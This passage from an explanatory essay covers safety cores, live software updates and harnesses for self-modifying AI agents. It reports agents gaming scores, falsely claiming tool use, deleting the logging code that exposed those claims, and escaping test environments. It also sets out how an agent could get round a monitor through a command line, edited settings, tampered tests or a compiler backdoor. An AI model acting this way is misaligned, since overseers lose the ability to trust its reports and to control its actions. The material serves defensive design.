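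The trusted code has to examine the details of a request as well as its type. In an exercise from the University of Washington's *Lecture* on the method, a program requests that a file be read into memory at an address outside the program's block. The guards don't apply because the operating system does the writing, so the trusted code has to check the address.

Even a request with valid details can be harmful. In Wahbe and colleagues' standard version, a program can read other programs' memory, so one that is also allowed to send messages could send out a password it found there. The eBPF verifier has the same limitation. It can't impose detailed restrictions on what each program may do, so KrakenGuard, which Ghosn and Kogias helped develop, adds rules to do this.

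Harm can also be accidental. *Heimdall* (2026) identifies nine kinds of bug that the eBPF verifier misses. For instance, a program may use the data a kernel function was supposed to supply without checking whether the function failed. Using Claude Opus 4.6, the paper's tool found and fixed nine such bugs in real programs, and developers acknowledged and fixed eight of them.

The damage an admitted program can do depends on the calls it is allowed to make. McCamant and Morrisett tested their sandbox on archives that contain their own decompression programs. A decompressor only needs to read the archive and write out the result, so at worst it produces a bad file or wastes time. A program that manages someone's email needs permission to send and delete messages, and it could delete every message without writing outside its own memory.

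## How can running code be replaced without breaking its invariants?

A checker examines code before it runs, but a bank's server may have to change versions while customers are using it. The new version then takes over data the old one stored and jobs it began. Engineers call this dynamic software updating, and it can go wrong even if both versions are correct.

### How two correct versions can make an incorrect update

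Suppose version 1 of a banking program stores balances in whole dollars and version 2 stores them in cents. A customer with $50 deposits $20. Version 1's deposit function reads the balance, 50, and calculates 70. Before the function writes the result, an update multiplies every stored balance by 100 and loads version 2. The old function is still on the call stack, the list of functions that have started but not finished, so it resumes and writes 70. Version 2 treats this as 70 cents, so the customer loses $69.30.

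Each version has a proof that it preserves an invariant. In version 1, the stored number is always the customer's money in dollars (I₁), and in version 2 it is always the money in cents (I₂). Neither proof covers a run in which version 1's code writes to version 2's data.

An update consists of the new code, a function T that converts the old state, and a moment for the switch. The two proofs fit together if the update meets these conditions:

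- I₁ holds at the moment of the switch.
- T turns every state that satisfies I₁ into one that satisfies I₂.
- None of version 1's code runs afterwards, and version 2 starts at a point where its proof requires only I₂.

Even the condition on I₁ needs care, because programs often break an invariant briefly during an operation. A transfer takes money out of one account before adding it to another, so the bank's total is wrong in between.

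### Loading the code and converting the data

Ginseng, a system for C programs from the University of Maryland, makes programs call every function through a pointer. To install an update, it redirects the pointers, so new calls reach the new code while functions already running finish with the old code. A server's main loop never finishes, so a change to it would never take effect. Programmers therefore mark the loop's body, and Ginseng's compiler turns it into a separate function that the server calls on each iteration.

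The programmer also writes the conversion functions. Ginseng converts many data items only when the program next uses them, and checks each time whether the item is already up to date. Without that check, $50 could be converted to 5,000 cents and then, by mistake, to 500,000. In *Practical Dynamic Software Updating*, Neamtiu (2008) tested Ginseng on changes accumulated over ten months to four years and found a modest slowdown.

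According to Hayden's *Clear, Correct, and Efficient Dynamic Software Updates* (2012), most updating systems try to work without changes to the program's own code. Kitsune, a later system from Maryland, instead has programmers write the updating steps into the program. Kitsune loads the complete new version at a point they have chosen and starts it from the beginning. The new version converts the old data, skips any startup work it doesn't need to repeat, and continues from the matching point in its own code. Because the whole program is replaced, no old function remains that could write old-format values into the converted data.

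### Finding a safe moment

A simple rule is to delay the update until none of the functions it changes is on the stack. This would have prevented the deposit error, but it doesn't prevent every error. In *Evaluating Dynamic Software Update Safety using Systematic Testing*, Hayden, Smith and colleagues describe a web server that counts requests. Version 1 adds one to the counter when it reads a request, and version 2 does so when it fetches the file. If the update happens between these steps, the server counts the request twice, even though neither changed function is on the stack.

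The problem is worse when several programs work together. *Efficient Dynamic Updates of Distributed Components Through Version Consistency* (Baresi, Ghezzi and colleagues) gives the example of a web portal that gets a security token from a login component and passes it to a processing component, which asks the login component to verify it. If engineers switch to a login component with stronger encryption after the token is issued but before it is verified, the new version rejects a valid token. The old login component was idle when it was replaced, so a check of its stack would have found nothing wrong.

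Kramer and Magee's *The evolving philosophers problem* (1990) describes a way to change such systems while they run, which requires a component to be quiescent before anyone replaces it. Baresi and colleagues explain that every job that might use the component, even indirectly, must finish, and no new one may start until the update is over. Here the portal and the processing component would both have to finish their current work and then wait. This is safe, but it can interrupt much of the service.

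*Tranquility* (Vandewoude, Ebraert and colleagues, 2007) proposed a weaker condition that causes less disruption. A component can change in the middle of a job if the job no longer needs it or hasn't used it yet. But this would allow the faulty login update, because the portal has finished with the login component and the processing component hasn't contacted it yet. The condition treats the processing component's request as independent of the portal's, but the token makes them dependent.

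Baresi and colleagues propose a condition called version consistency, which requires that a job and all the smaller jobs it starts never use both the old and new versions of a component. Engineers can then replace the login component before it issues the token or after it verifies the token, but not in between. The proof assumes that separate jobs don't interfere with each other and that the switch is instantaneous.

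Programmers can also choose the update points themselves. They usually pick the start of the loop that handles requests, when the server has finished one request and hasn't begun the next. Updating there rules out both the wrong balance and the double count, as long as the server handles one request at a time.

### Comparing the timing rules

Hayden and colleagues compared rules for timing updates on successive releases of the servers OpenSSH, vsftpd and ngIRCd. They ran tests that both the old and new versions should pass, and considered an update at every possible moment during each test, about 14.2 million in all. They could skip most of the runs because many moments were provably equivalent.

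One of the rules checks types and lets an old function keep running if it can't later use any data or call any function whose type has changed. That wouldn't protect the bank customer, because dollars and cents can both be ordinary integers.

| Timing rule | Updates that failed | Harmless moments allowed |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 1.87 million | 100% |
| No changed function on the stack | about 495 | 59% |
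| Type check | about 49,000 | 68% |
| Points chosen by the programmer | 0 | 0.14% |

Hayden and colleagues conclude that programmer-chosen update points work best. Their tests found no failures at these points, but that result is less decisive than it looks because only about 17,700 of the tests used them. The stack check failed in roughly one of every 15,000 updates it allowed, so at the same rate we would expect only about one failure in 17,700 tests. The better argument for programmer-chosen points is that they rule out errors like the double count by design.

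Restricting updates to the few points the programmers chose did little harm, since the servers usually returned to one within a millisecond, though a large download could take longer. This approach also took the least work. The stack check would have blocked every update in the study if the programmers had not first restructured the servers, because functions that the updates changed were always on the stack.

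### Why no test can recognise every valid update

*A formal framework for on-line software version change* (Gupta, Jalote and Barua, 1996) defines an update as valid if the program eventually reaches a state that the new version could have reached by itself. It proves that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary update is valid.

Baresi and colleagues give a short proof for a similar definition. A job calculates g(g(2)), and the answer has to be 0. The old version of g returns 0 for every number. The new version works as follows:

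- For 2, it returns 1.
- For 1, it returns 0.
- For any other number, it runs some program h and then returns 0.

Both versions are correct. The old one gives g(g(2)) = g(0) = 0, and the new one gives g(g(2)) = g(1) = 0. But if the update happens between the two calls, the old g has already returned 0, so the new g receives 0 and runs h. The job then finishes only if h does. A test that worked for every update would therefore solve the halting problem for h, which is impossible.

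Engineers can still use rules that reject every invalid update but sometimes reject a valid one, as the checkers for untrusted code do. For example, version consistency forbids switching between the two calls to g, whatever h does. This delays a harmless update if h finishes, but nobody has to analyse h. Gupta and colleagues likewise found conditions that guarantee validity for programs in a procedural language. The result also doesn't rule out proving a particular update correct.

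### Verifying a particular update

In *Specifying and Verifying the Correctness of Dynamic Software Updates*, Hayden, Magill and colleagues (2012) object to Gupta and colleagues' definition. One release of vsftpd, a file server, introduced a limit on connections from a single computer. Suppose the limit is five and a computer already has eight connections open. A good update would keep all eight open, but the new version could never have reached eight on its own. If the connections stay open indefinitely, the update fails the definition. An update that disconnected everyone would satisfy it, even though that is no better than restarting the server.

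Some researchers argue that programmers should specify what a server's users are entitled to expect. For a database, the specification might be that a value stored before an update can still be retrieved afterwards, unless someone has changed it.

Their method merges the old version, the new version and the conversion function into one ordinary program:

1. The merged program contains both versions of each function, and a flag records whether the update has happened.
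2. When old code calls a function, the program uses the flag to choose the version.
3. At each permitted update point, the program makes an arbitrary choice. It either carries on or runs the conversion and sets the flag.

A verification tool that checks every possible choice also checks every possible time for the update. Hayden and colleagues prove that the merged program meets its specification exactly when the updated program does, so engineers can verify updates with existing tools that have no special support for them.

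They tried this on six updates to Redis, a database server with about 12,000 lines of code. Four of the updates needed a conversion function. Otter, a tool that explores a program's paths without fixing all its inputs, checked every specification they tried, usually in under a minute. It also caught the mistakes they deliberately put in the conversions. Checking a merged program took about four times as long on average as checking a single version.

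The Redis results are closer to thorough testing than to proof. To keep the analysis manageable, Hayden and colleagues allowed only one arbitrary operation between storing a value and reading it. They also left out the server's main loop and its network code, and their method doesn't cover multithreaded programs.

Thor, a tool that can produce full proofs, could not handle Redis. It did better with small programs, such as one whose new version no longer allowed duplicate items in a list. Thor proved that the conversion kept every item, but not that it left only one copy of each. If duplicates remain, the new version may delete only one copy of an item and leave another in the list. Thor also found an accidental error in the conversion code that could have crashed the program.

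### Patching a running Linux kernel

Administrators often delay security patches for the Linux kernel because installing them normally requires a restart. Arnold and Kaashoek's *Ksplice* describes a system that installs them without one. Ksplice compiles the kernel with and without the patch and compares the machine code to find which functions differ. It then loads the new versions and overwrites the start of each old function with a jump to its replacement.

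Before writing the jumps, Ksplice stops normal work on all processors for about 0.7 milliseconds and checks that no thread is running an old function or due to return to one. If the check fails, it tries again later and gives up after several failures. It can't automatically replace a function that is always on some thread's stack, such as the main scheduling function, where sleeping threads wait.

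Compilers often copy short functions into the functions that call them, so comparing the source code would not be enough to find all the code that a patch changes. If Ksplice replaced only the original function, the copies would still contain the old code. In Arnold and Kaashoek's evaluation, 20 of the 64 patches changed a function that the compiler had copied this way, but programmers had marked only four of those functions for copying.

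The 64 patches fixed all the documented vulnerabilities from May 2005 to May 2008 that affected 32-bit x86 kernels and could do more than deny service. Ksplice installed 56 of them without additional code. The other eight needed about 17 extra lines each, because seven changed how the kernel set up some of its data and one added a field to existing records. The kernel passed a stress test after each update, and the four working attacks that Arnold and Kaashoek tried no longer succeeded.

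Security patches are an easy case because they are usually small, and 35 of the 64 changed five lines or fewer. Ksplice also relies on a programmer to notice when a patch changes the meaning of stored data. For example, a patch that switches account balances from dollars to cents could pass the stack check and still leave every balance wrong if nobody wrote code to convert the stored values.

Linux has had its own live-patching system since 2015. It switches tasks to the new code one at a time instead of stopping the whole machine. A task can switch when none of the functions being replaced is on its stack, or when it leaves the kernel and returns to an ordinary program. Until every task has switched, old and new code run side by side and share the same data, so a patch must keep that data usable by both versions. It can store new fields separately from the existing records, and run conversion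 code once all the tasks have switched.

### What a self-modifying system inherits

An agent that rewrites its own tools faces the same problem whenever it switches to a new version. Suppose its old invoice tool marks each invoice as paid and then sends the money, while the new tool sends the money first. Used alone, either tool pays every invoice once. But if the agent switches after the old tool marks an invoice and before it sends the money, the new tool skips that invoice because it is already marked as paid.

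The agent could avoid this by switching only between invoices, and it could reuse that update point each time it rewrites the tool. If it has delegated work to other agents that still follow the old version, it would also have to wait for them, as with the login component. An agent whose tasks take days might rarely reach a safe point.

With a safety core, safety doesn't depend on invariants inside the untrusted component, such as the rover's retrained network, which reduces the problem. But a monitor protects only the properties it checks, so one that enforces a spending limit would not detect an unpaid invoice. Switching can also leave the parts of a Simplex system working against each other. Feiler and Li, in *Consistency in Dynamic Reconfiguration*, give the example of two pendulums carrying a rod, which drift out of line if one switches to its fallback and ignores the shared coordinator's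 commands.

Frequent changes also make it harder to establish which code is running. To patch a kernel again, Ksplice needs source code that includes all the earlier patches, and it aborts if the running code doesn't match. A self-modifying system would need an equally exact record of its own changes, because a data conversion written for one version may corrupt the data of another.

Going back to an earlier version is also an update. Ksplice can reverse a patch by removing its jumps, but this doesn't restore the old data. Programmers can therefore attach extra code to run on reversal. If the bank returned to version 1 after a customer's balance had reached 7,050 cents, the old program couldn't store the last 50 cents. Restoring a copy of the balances from before the update would avoid the rounding but would lose every deposit made since.

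## What must protect the safety core of a system that rewrites itself?

The rover's network changed about 71,000 times without weakening its safety proof, because retraining had no access to the monitor. An agent that edits files, installs software and writes its own tools may have access to its monitor. The US Air Force faced a similar problem in the early 1970s, when it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Many of them would write their own programs, and the operating system that kept their data apart was also a program on that computer.

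*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) presents the findings of a panel that the Air Force asked for a computer security plan. The panel warned that a hostile user could modify the operating system to skip its security checks. Existing systems had controls, but their designers had designed them only to guard against accidents. The panel saw little chance of making such a system secure by adding protection afterwards.

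### Three requirements

The study's answer is now known as the reference monitor, a mechanism that controls every access to data. It has to meet three requirements:

1. The system always invokes it, so no access can go around it.
2. It is tamperproof.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Sha's sorter meets all three. ComplexFastSort can reach the list only through permute, it can't change permute's code, and permute is short enough to prove correct.

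An agent can defeat the first requirement without touching the monitor. Suppose its payment tool enforces a limit of £1,000 a day, but the agent also has a command line and the password to the bank account. It can make a payment from the command line, where the limit doesn't apply. In 2026, AI companies reported several cases in which agents got out of their test environments and reached outside systems, so at least one route out of each environment lacked an effective check.

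Tamperproofing has to cover the data the monitor reads as well as its code. If the payment limit is in a settings file that the agent can edit, the agent can raise it to £1 million. The monitor will then allow payments up to that amount, even though its code hasn't changed since it was verified and its proof is still correct.

The third requirement exists because attacks on a system can reveal flaws but can't show that there are none. Other organizations at the time hired "tiger teams" to break into computers, and Anderson notes that every known attempt had succeeded. The panel adds that even if a team had failed, the system's security would still have been unknown. Similarly, an agent's failure to escape its monitor so far doesn't show that the monitor is secure.

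### What the core includes

A system that rewrites itself needs a way to decide which changes to keep, in addition to the monitor, the fallback and the switch. An agent that can influence this decision may be able to get a harmful change accepted without attacking the monitor.

| Part of the core | What an agent could do with access to it |
|---|---|
| Evaluator | Give every new version full marks |
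| Test data | Replace hard tests with easy ones, or memorise the answers |
| Credentials | Log in as the person who is allowed to change the monitor |
| Logs | Delete evidence that the evaluator or a human relies on |
| Build tools | Add code to the monitor that doesn't appear in its source |
| Rule for accepting changes | Lower the pass mark |

The test data and credentials must be secret as well as tamperproof, since an agent can misuse them just by reading them. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar boundary. Its definition allows an agent to revise its own internal checks, but not the final scoring, the verification of outcomes or the records that determine the result.

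Zhang, Hu and colleagues saw what can happen without that boundary in their Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), a coding agent that rewrites its own code and is scored on the results. The agent sometimes claimed to have used a tool, such as a program that runs tests, when it had not. The researchers had it try to fix this fault, and detected false claims using special markers in its logs. One version removed the code that logged the markers. It got a perfect score because the check no longer found any false claims, but the fault remained. The researchers had told the agent not to change the markers, so the instruction was no substitute for keeping the logging code out of its reach.

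### What seL4 proves

All these parts run on an operating system, and a flaw there could expose them all. The seL4 kernel probably has the strongest known guarantees. Klein and colleagues proved in 2009 that its roughly 8,700 lines of C behave as its abstract specification requires, whatever system calls programs make. This rules out crashes and many common security holes, such as writing past the end of a buffer. Later proofs showed that in a correctly configured system, a program can't read or change another program's data without permission.

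The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, about 600 lines of assembly code, the boot code and the cache handling were correct. Researchers later extended the proof to the compiled code on some processors, so it no longer assumes a correct compiler there. The secrecy proof doesn't cover information that leaks through timing.

seL4 could keep an agent out of the evaluator's memory, which would go a long way towards the second requirement. But it enforces whatever permissions the engineers set. If they give the agent write access to the test data, the proof still holds and the agent can replace the tests. The proof also doesn't establish that the evaluator scores the right thing.

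### L3M: new tools without new permissions

seL4 represents permissions as capabilities, which are tokens that a program can't forge. Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, use the same idea for agents that write their own tools. L3M, developed at Amazon, is a harness, meaning the software around a language model that carries out its requests. It is written in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant.

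A human writes a grant that lists what the agent may do. At startup, L3M creates a token for each permission in the grant. A network token, for example, contains the names of the websites the agent may contact. Every operation that touches files, the network or another program requires the matching token, so code without a network token can't express a request to fetch a page. Eisenach and colleagues assume that an attacker may take over the model completely, for instance by planting instructions on a web page. The attacker can then change the model's requests, but not which tokens it has.

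Suppose the agent wants to collect all the "to do" notes in a large project. Instead of reading each file through the model, it can write a short program to find them. L3M checks the program in three ways before offering it to the agent as a tool:

1. It checks the program's form before Lean processes it, because processing source code can itself run code. It also rejects programs that create tokens, use unsafe features or add assumptions to Lean's logic.
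2. The program has to list the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files. Lean's type checker rejects it if it uses any kind that isn't on the list.
3. L3M offers the program only if the agent's existing tokens cover the whole list.

The program can therefore save the agent work, but it shouldn't be able to reach anything the agent couldn't already reach. WebAssembly modules are restricted in the same way, except that here the agent itself writes the new code.

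In L3M, only a human can approve a build file written by an agent. L3M stores a fingerprint of the file's exact bytes, so any later edit cancels the approval. Eisenach and colleagues also describe splitting the work between two agents, where one can compile a program but not run it and the other can run it but not change it. The compiler needs its own sandbox too, because building a program can execute parts of it.

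### What L3M's theorems leave open

Eisenach and colleagues prove theorems about the code that L3M actually runs. They are unusually clear about the limits of each one:

| What the theorem establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| File tools can't name a path outside the agent's directories | Links that lead outside, which L3M checks at run time |
| L3M creates only tokens that the grant allows | Forgery, which checks during the build prevent without a proof |
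| A new child agent gets no permission beyond its parent's | Permissions that a human adds later |
| Child agents can't together spend more than their parent's budget | Anything after a single round of loans |
| Accepted programs directly use only approved building blocks | Whether those blocks and Lean's processing of the program are safe |

Under the budget theorem, the children's limits plus what the parent has left never exceed the parent's limit. A parent with 100 model calls that lends 40 to one child and 30 to another has at most 30 left. Extending the theorem to a whole run would require another invariant for later loans and repayments.

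Working out the exact bound on permissions also showed that an agent's descendants can have access beyond the grant that the human wrote, which is easy to miss. A child also gets access to its parent's own branches of the project, which the parent's grant doesn't list. This applies even to the first child, so the proved bound explicitly includes these branches.

L3M does best on Anderson's first requirement, because its tokens make it hard for the agent to act without a check. It meets the second only if the human doesn't give the agent permission to use an unrestricted command line. An agent with that permission could reach its own grant file and the central record of permissions with one command, and only a review of that command could stop it.

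The third requirement is the hardest for L3M to meet. Its trusted computing base includes the Linux kernel, Lean's compiler, Git and several other programs, much more than anyone could verify completely. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that they argue, rather than prove, that the individual checks make the whole system safe. In particular, there is no proof that a malicious program can't affect the computer while Lean is loading it. L3M is therefore closer to a careful design with some verified parts than to a verified safety core.

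The tokens also don't prevent misuse of permissions that the agent legitimately has, any more than a sandbox prevents misuse of permitted calls.

### What the restrictions cost

Eisenach and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 up to three attempts at each of 37 command-line tasks. These are the shares it solved with different harnesses:

| Harness | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, all permission checks off | 59.5% |
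| L3M with a command line, no reviews | 41.7% |
| L3M with only reversible or pre-limited tools | 27.0% |
| The same, without programs written by the agent | 24.3% |

The agent solved about a third fewer tasks without the command line. The larger gap to Claude Code is probably weaker evidence of the restrictions' effect, because nobody had tuned L3M for such tasks. The last two rows differ by only one task out of 37, so there is hardly any evidence yet that the agent's own tools are useful, though the instructions didn't encourage it to write them. The benchmark measured only how much work the agent could do and included no attempts to break out.

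### Deciding which changes to keep

L3M limits what new code can reach, but an agent can still make itself worse within those limits. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, test changes before making them permanent. When their agent fails, it writes itself a new behaviour rule. The harness then replays up to three earlier failures and up to two sessions that went at least partly well. It keeps the rule if the target score rises by at least 0.05 in one of the failures and no score falls by 0.05 or more in any session.

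In 16 runs, these replays led to the rejection of 383 rules. Of those, 211 had fixed their target problem but made something else worse. A harness that checked only the target problem would have kept all 211. Some of these side effects may be due to chance, because agents behave differently from run to run and Tayebati and colleagues didn't measure how often a second replay would give the same verdict. Even so, the figure is a good reason to test for side effects.

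When there is nothing suitable to replay, the harness checks the next three sessions instead, which is a much weaker test. With no earlier record, it treats the previous failure rate as 100%. If the failure actually happens in half of all sessions, a useless rule has a 7 in 8 chance of being accepted, because one session without the failure is enough. This test also can't detect side effects.

The agent has no tool that can edit the evaluator, the stored sessions, the acceptance test or its records, which are most of the core parts in the table. But Tayebati and colleagues assume that the agent isn't trying to get around the harness, for example by storing instructions somewhere else. A new rule also has to be in force during its trial. The harness controls whether the rule is kept, but a separate monitor would still have to check what the agent does during the trial.

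### When the evaluator is wrong

Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, describes a research agent with a stricter division. The agent may propose changes to its prompts, tools, skills and memory, but it may not change what Ganesan calls the kernel, which contains the scoring programs, the hidden tests, the budget and the rule for accepting changes. The system rejects any proposal that alters a single byte of a kernel file. It also rejects changes that lower the scores noticeably or raise the cost by more than half, and holds back suspiciously large improvements for a human to examine.

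This protection has had very little testing. Only one of the system's changes to itself reached the acceptance test, which rejected it for doubling the cost. All the discoveries Ganesan reports came from the system's original version.

The agents still exploited the scoring without editing the kernel. One task was to build the smallest possible neural network that adds two numbers, scored by its number of adjustable parameters. An agent moved four parameters into the program as fixed constants and claimed to have only one, when a strict count gave five. In a planet-finding task, another agent noticed that the score put no limit on credit for one-off dips in a star's brightness, and submitted 240 of them. Agents exploited lenient scoring four times, and two of the hidden tests remained exploitable for a full round of the search before Ganesan fixed them.

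A tamperproof evaluator can therefore still give bad changes high marks, so it must also meet the third requirement. Checking an evaluator is difficult. In a later experiment, one agent wrote the scoring program for a new task and others looked for faults in it. The program ranked solutions the wrong way round, and none of the checks caught the error. Reading the agents' notes may help, since the agents had openly described the exploit in two of the four cases. Ganesan saw no attempts to read the hidden tests or escape the sandbox, but did not search the records systematically for them.

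Even correct, secret tests wear out. If a system keeps whichever versions do best on the same hidden tests, it gradually selects versions that suit those particular tests. Wei and colleagues calculate what a reliable decision would take with fresh tests in every round. With K candidates per round, T rounds, m new tasks per round and an accepted probability δ of ever keeping a harmful change, a candidate's measured improvement has to exceed

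√(2 ln(KT/δ) / m)

For 5 candidates, 20 rounds, 1,000 tasks and a 5% risk, this comes to 12 percentage points. Confirming a one-point improvement would take about 152,000 new tasks in each round. The formula is conservative, and sharper statistics could reduce these numbers when the old and new versions agree on most tasks. But replaying five sessions is still far from a guarantee.

### Leaving the verdict to a proof checker

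Mathematics avoids much of this difficulty because a program can check a proof exactly. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, let agents rewrite their own methods, prompts and tools for proving theorems in Lean. A fixed program outside the agents' control decides whether they have succeeded. It ignores the agents' reports and rechecks each proof together with the original theorem. It also rejects placeholders for missing steps, which Lean otherwise accepts, and commands that could swap in an easier theorem. The agents' code runs in a separate process on a copy of the files, and the checking program undoes or rejects any change to its own files.

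After 15 rounds, the best agent solved 45.1% of 244 problems not used in the selection, compared with 12.7% for the original. This was a single run, and another might do noticeably better or worse. But it shows that an agent can improve considerably while the code that evaluates it stays fixed.

Several successful versions of the agents tried early on to settle questions with native_decide, a Lean command that runs compiled code and accepts the answer. A proof that uses it depends on Lean's compiler as well as the much smaller proof checker. The fixed program evidently allowed this, whereas L3M's ban on extra assumptions would exclude it. The proofs may all be correct, but selection favoured a shortcut that enlarged the trusted computing base even though nobody changed the core.

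The theorems also need protection, as specifications do during proof repair. An agent can work on L3M's own source code, and Eisenach and colleagues point out that although the compiler rejects a change that violates one of L3M's theorems, it accepts a change that rewrites the theorem. They conclude that someone other than the agent making the improvements must hold the specification and the evaluation criteria.

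## Who checks an upgrade to the safety core?

Even if an agent can't change its own safety core, somebody else will have to. Cores contain bugs, as Google's contest showed for Native Client's checker. New hardware can make a verified model wrong. For example, a car with different brakes needs a different stopping distance. Hazards also appear that the original rules don't cover.

Ethereum shows the danger of code that nobody can change. It is a blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly, and it runs programs called smart contracts that hold and transfer money. Normally, nobody can edit a contract after its creation, even to fix a bug. *Specification is Law* (Antonino, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) describes a wallet contract that checks a customer's balance, sends the money and then subtracts it from the balance. In one version, sending the money also hands control to the customer's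 own program, which can request another withdrawal before the subtraction. A customer with 10 coins could repeat this until the wallet was empty. Attackers used a similar bug to take about $53 million from a contract called the DAO.

The core needs upgrades, and each upgrade needs checking. If the old core checks the new one, a flaw in the old core can let a flawed successor through. If a separate program checks the new core instead, that program joins the trusted computing base and will eventually need upgrades too.

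### A back door that isn't in the source code

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that reading the source code of an upgrade isn't enough. His attack works through the compiler:

1. The attacker changes the compiler so that it adds a back door whenever it compiles the login program.
2. The attacker makes a second change, so that the compiler adds both changes whenever it compiles its own source code.
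3. The attacker compiles this version once and then restores the original source.

The source code of both programs is now clean. But every compiler built with the altered one contains both changes, so every new login program has the back door. An agent that once had access to the compiler for its monitor could do the same, and a proof about the monitor's source code wouldn't reveal it.

David A. Wheeler's answer, which he developed in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation, uses a second, independent compiler, T, to check the suspect compiler, A. T compiles A's source code to produce a compiler X. X's machine code differs from A's because T translates programs differently, but X should behave as the source code says. Then X compiles the same source code to produce Y. If A is clean and came from compiling its own source, Y should match A bit for bit. If A contains a back door that isn't in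 the source, the two will differ.

The compilers must always produce the same output from the same input. T can contain bugs or even back doors, as long as none of them affects this test. This is a weaker requirement than the independent failures that Knight and Leveson tested for. Two compilers are very unlikely to contain the same back door by accident, whereas two programmers can easily make the same mistake. An attacker with access to both compilers could still put the same back door in each. Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one with a deliberate back door.

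A match shows only that the program corresponds to its source code. If the source of a new monitor permits a dangerous command, the monitor will still pass the check.

### Why a formal system can't prove its own proofs reliable

A core could demand a proof that its successor is safe. Let T be the formal system in which it checks proofs, and suppose T is consistent and includes basic arithmetic. Write □φ for "T proves φ". To rely on T's proofs in general, the core would need T to prove, for every statement φ,

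□φ → φ

Löb's theorem rules this out. It states that if T proves □φ → φ for some statement φ, then T proves φ. So if T proved □φ → φ for every φ, it would prove that 0 = 1. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that T can't prove its own consistency, is the case where φ is "0 = 1".

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L, constructed with Gödel's methods, that is equivalent to □L → φ. Assume that T proves □φ → φ.

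1. If T proves L, it also proves □L → φ, because the two are equivalent.
2. If T proves L, it can also prove □L, by checking the proof. Together these give a proof of φ. T can carry out this whole argument, so it proves □L → □φ.
3. With the assumption, T therefore proves □L → φ.
4. But that is equivalent to L. T has now proved L, and so it can prove □L.
5. Steps 3 and 4 together give φ.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) applies this to a machine that builds its own successor. Suppose a core permits an action only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe, and the successor follows the same rule. By examining the successor's code, the core can prove that every action the successor permits will have a safety proof. To conclude that those actions will be safe without having seen the proofs, the core needs □φ → φ for every statement φ of the form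 "this action is safe". By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only for actions it can already prove safe, so the core can't approve even an exact copy of itself.

The obstacle arises only if the successor will go on accepting new proofs. If an upgrade gives the car a new stopping-distance formula, the old core can require a proof that the formula keeps the car from hitting the wall. Löb's theorem doesn't rule out such a proof, because the result is an ordinary theorem about braking.

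### Stronger theories and weaker promises

One way round the obstacle is for the core to use a stronger theory than its successor. Let T₁ be T with the added assumption that everything T proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. A core that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, but after ten upgrades the core uses T itself, and the sequence has no weaker theory for the next successor. Mathematicians can extend the numbering past the finite numbers, but any descending sequence still ends after finitely many steps.

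Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions in which the theories don't get weaker. In one, each theory accepts the next one's proofs on a condition that it can verify for any particular number but not for all numbers at once. As a side effect, the theory proves that standard set theory contains a contradiction, which few mathematicians believe. In the other, the safety proofs hold for k more generations, but the theory can't determine how large k is.

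In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) calls these constructions clever but proposes that the first agent should only have to show that its successor's conclusions are "assertible", a weaker requirement than showing that they are true. Weaver also mentions restricting which parts of its source code a machine may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents reason about their own reasoning, and offers two replacement logics.

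Other researchers ask for less than a proof. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study agents that choose actions by expected value, because the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They sketch conditions under which such agents keep their properties over time.

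These approaches may suit agents that already base their decisions on estimates, but they would weaken a verified core because small risks would add up over many upgrades.

### How Milawa replaces its own proof checker

A core can also compare every successor with one fixed specification. Milawa, a theorem prover, replaces its own proof checker ten times in this way. Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, explain that the original checker accepts only proofs that spell out every basic step. Later checkers accept common sequences of steps as a single step, which makes proofs much shorter. Before Milawa installs a new checker, the current one has to accept a proof of the following claim:

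*Whenever the new checker accepts a proof of φ, there is a full proof of φ that the original checker would accept.*

The first upgrade required 1.7 gigabytes of proofs, but the upgrades made checking much faster. On one test proof, the second checker took almost nine hours and the last one took less than three minutes. Davis and Myreen couldn't construct a version of that proof for the original checker, even with more than 25 gigabytes of memory.

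Löb's theorem isn't an obstacle, because the claim is only about how two checkers compare, not about whether everything the original checker can prove is true. Small departures can't build up over successive upgrades, because each successor is compared with the original. But if the original checker were unsound, it might accept a false proof that a bad successor was acceptable.

Davis and Myreen therefore proved that the original was sound, using another theorem prover, HOL4, which has a stronger logic. Their proof covers Milawa's logic, the 1,700 lines of its kernel and the machine code that runs the kernel. It establishes that Milawa will never prove a false statement, however anyone uses the upgrade command. The result still depends on the correctness of HOL4, a model of the processor and a small amount of unverified C code.

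In *Candle*, Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar (2025) went on to verify a prover with a more powerful logic. Candle is a copy of the theorem prover HOL Light, and they proved in HOL4 that every fact it exports is valid, again down to the machine code. But HOL4 uses the same logic as HOL Light, so by Gödel's theorem it can't prove that logic sound without an extra assumption, unless the logic is inconsistent. People have to accept the assumption for other reasons, such as having used it for a long time without finding a contradiction.

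Independent provers can also check each other's proofs, much as Wheeler checks one compiler with another. Davis and Myreen noted in 2015 that the tools for this had trouble with large proofs.

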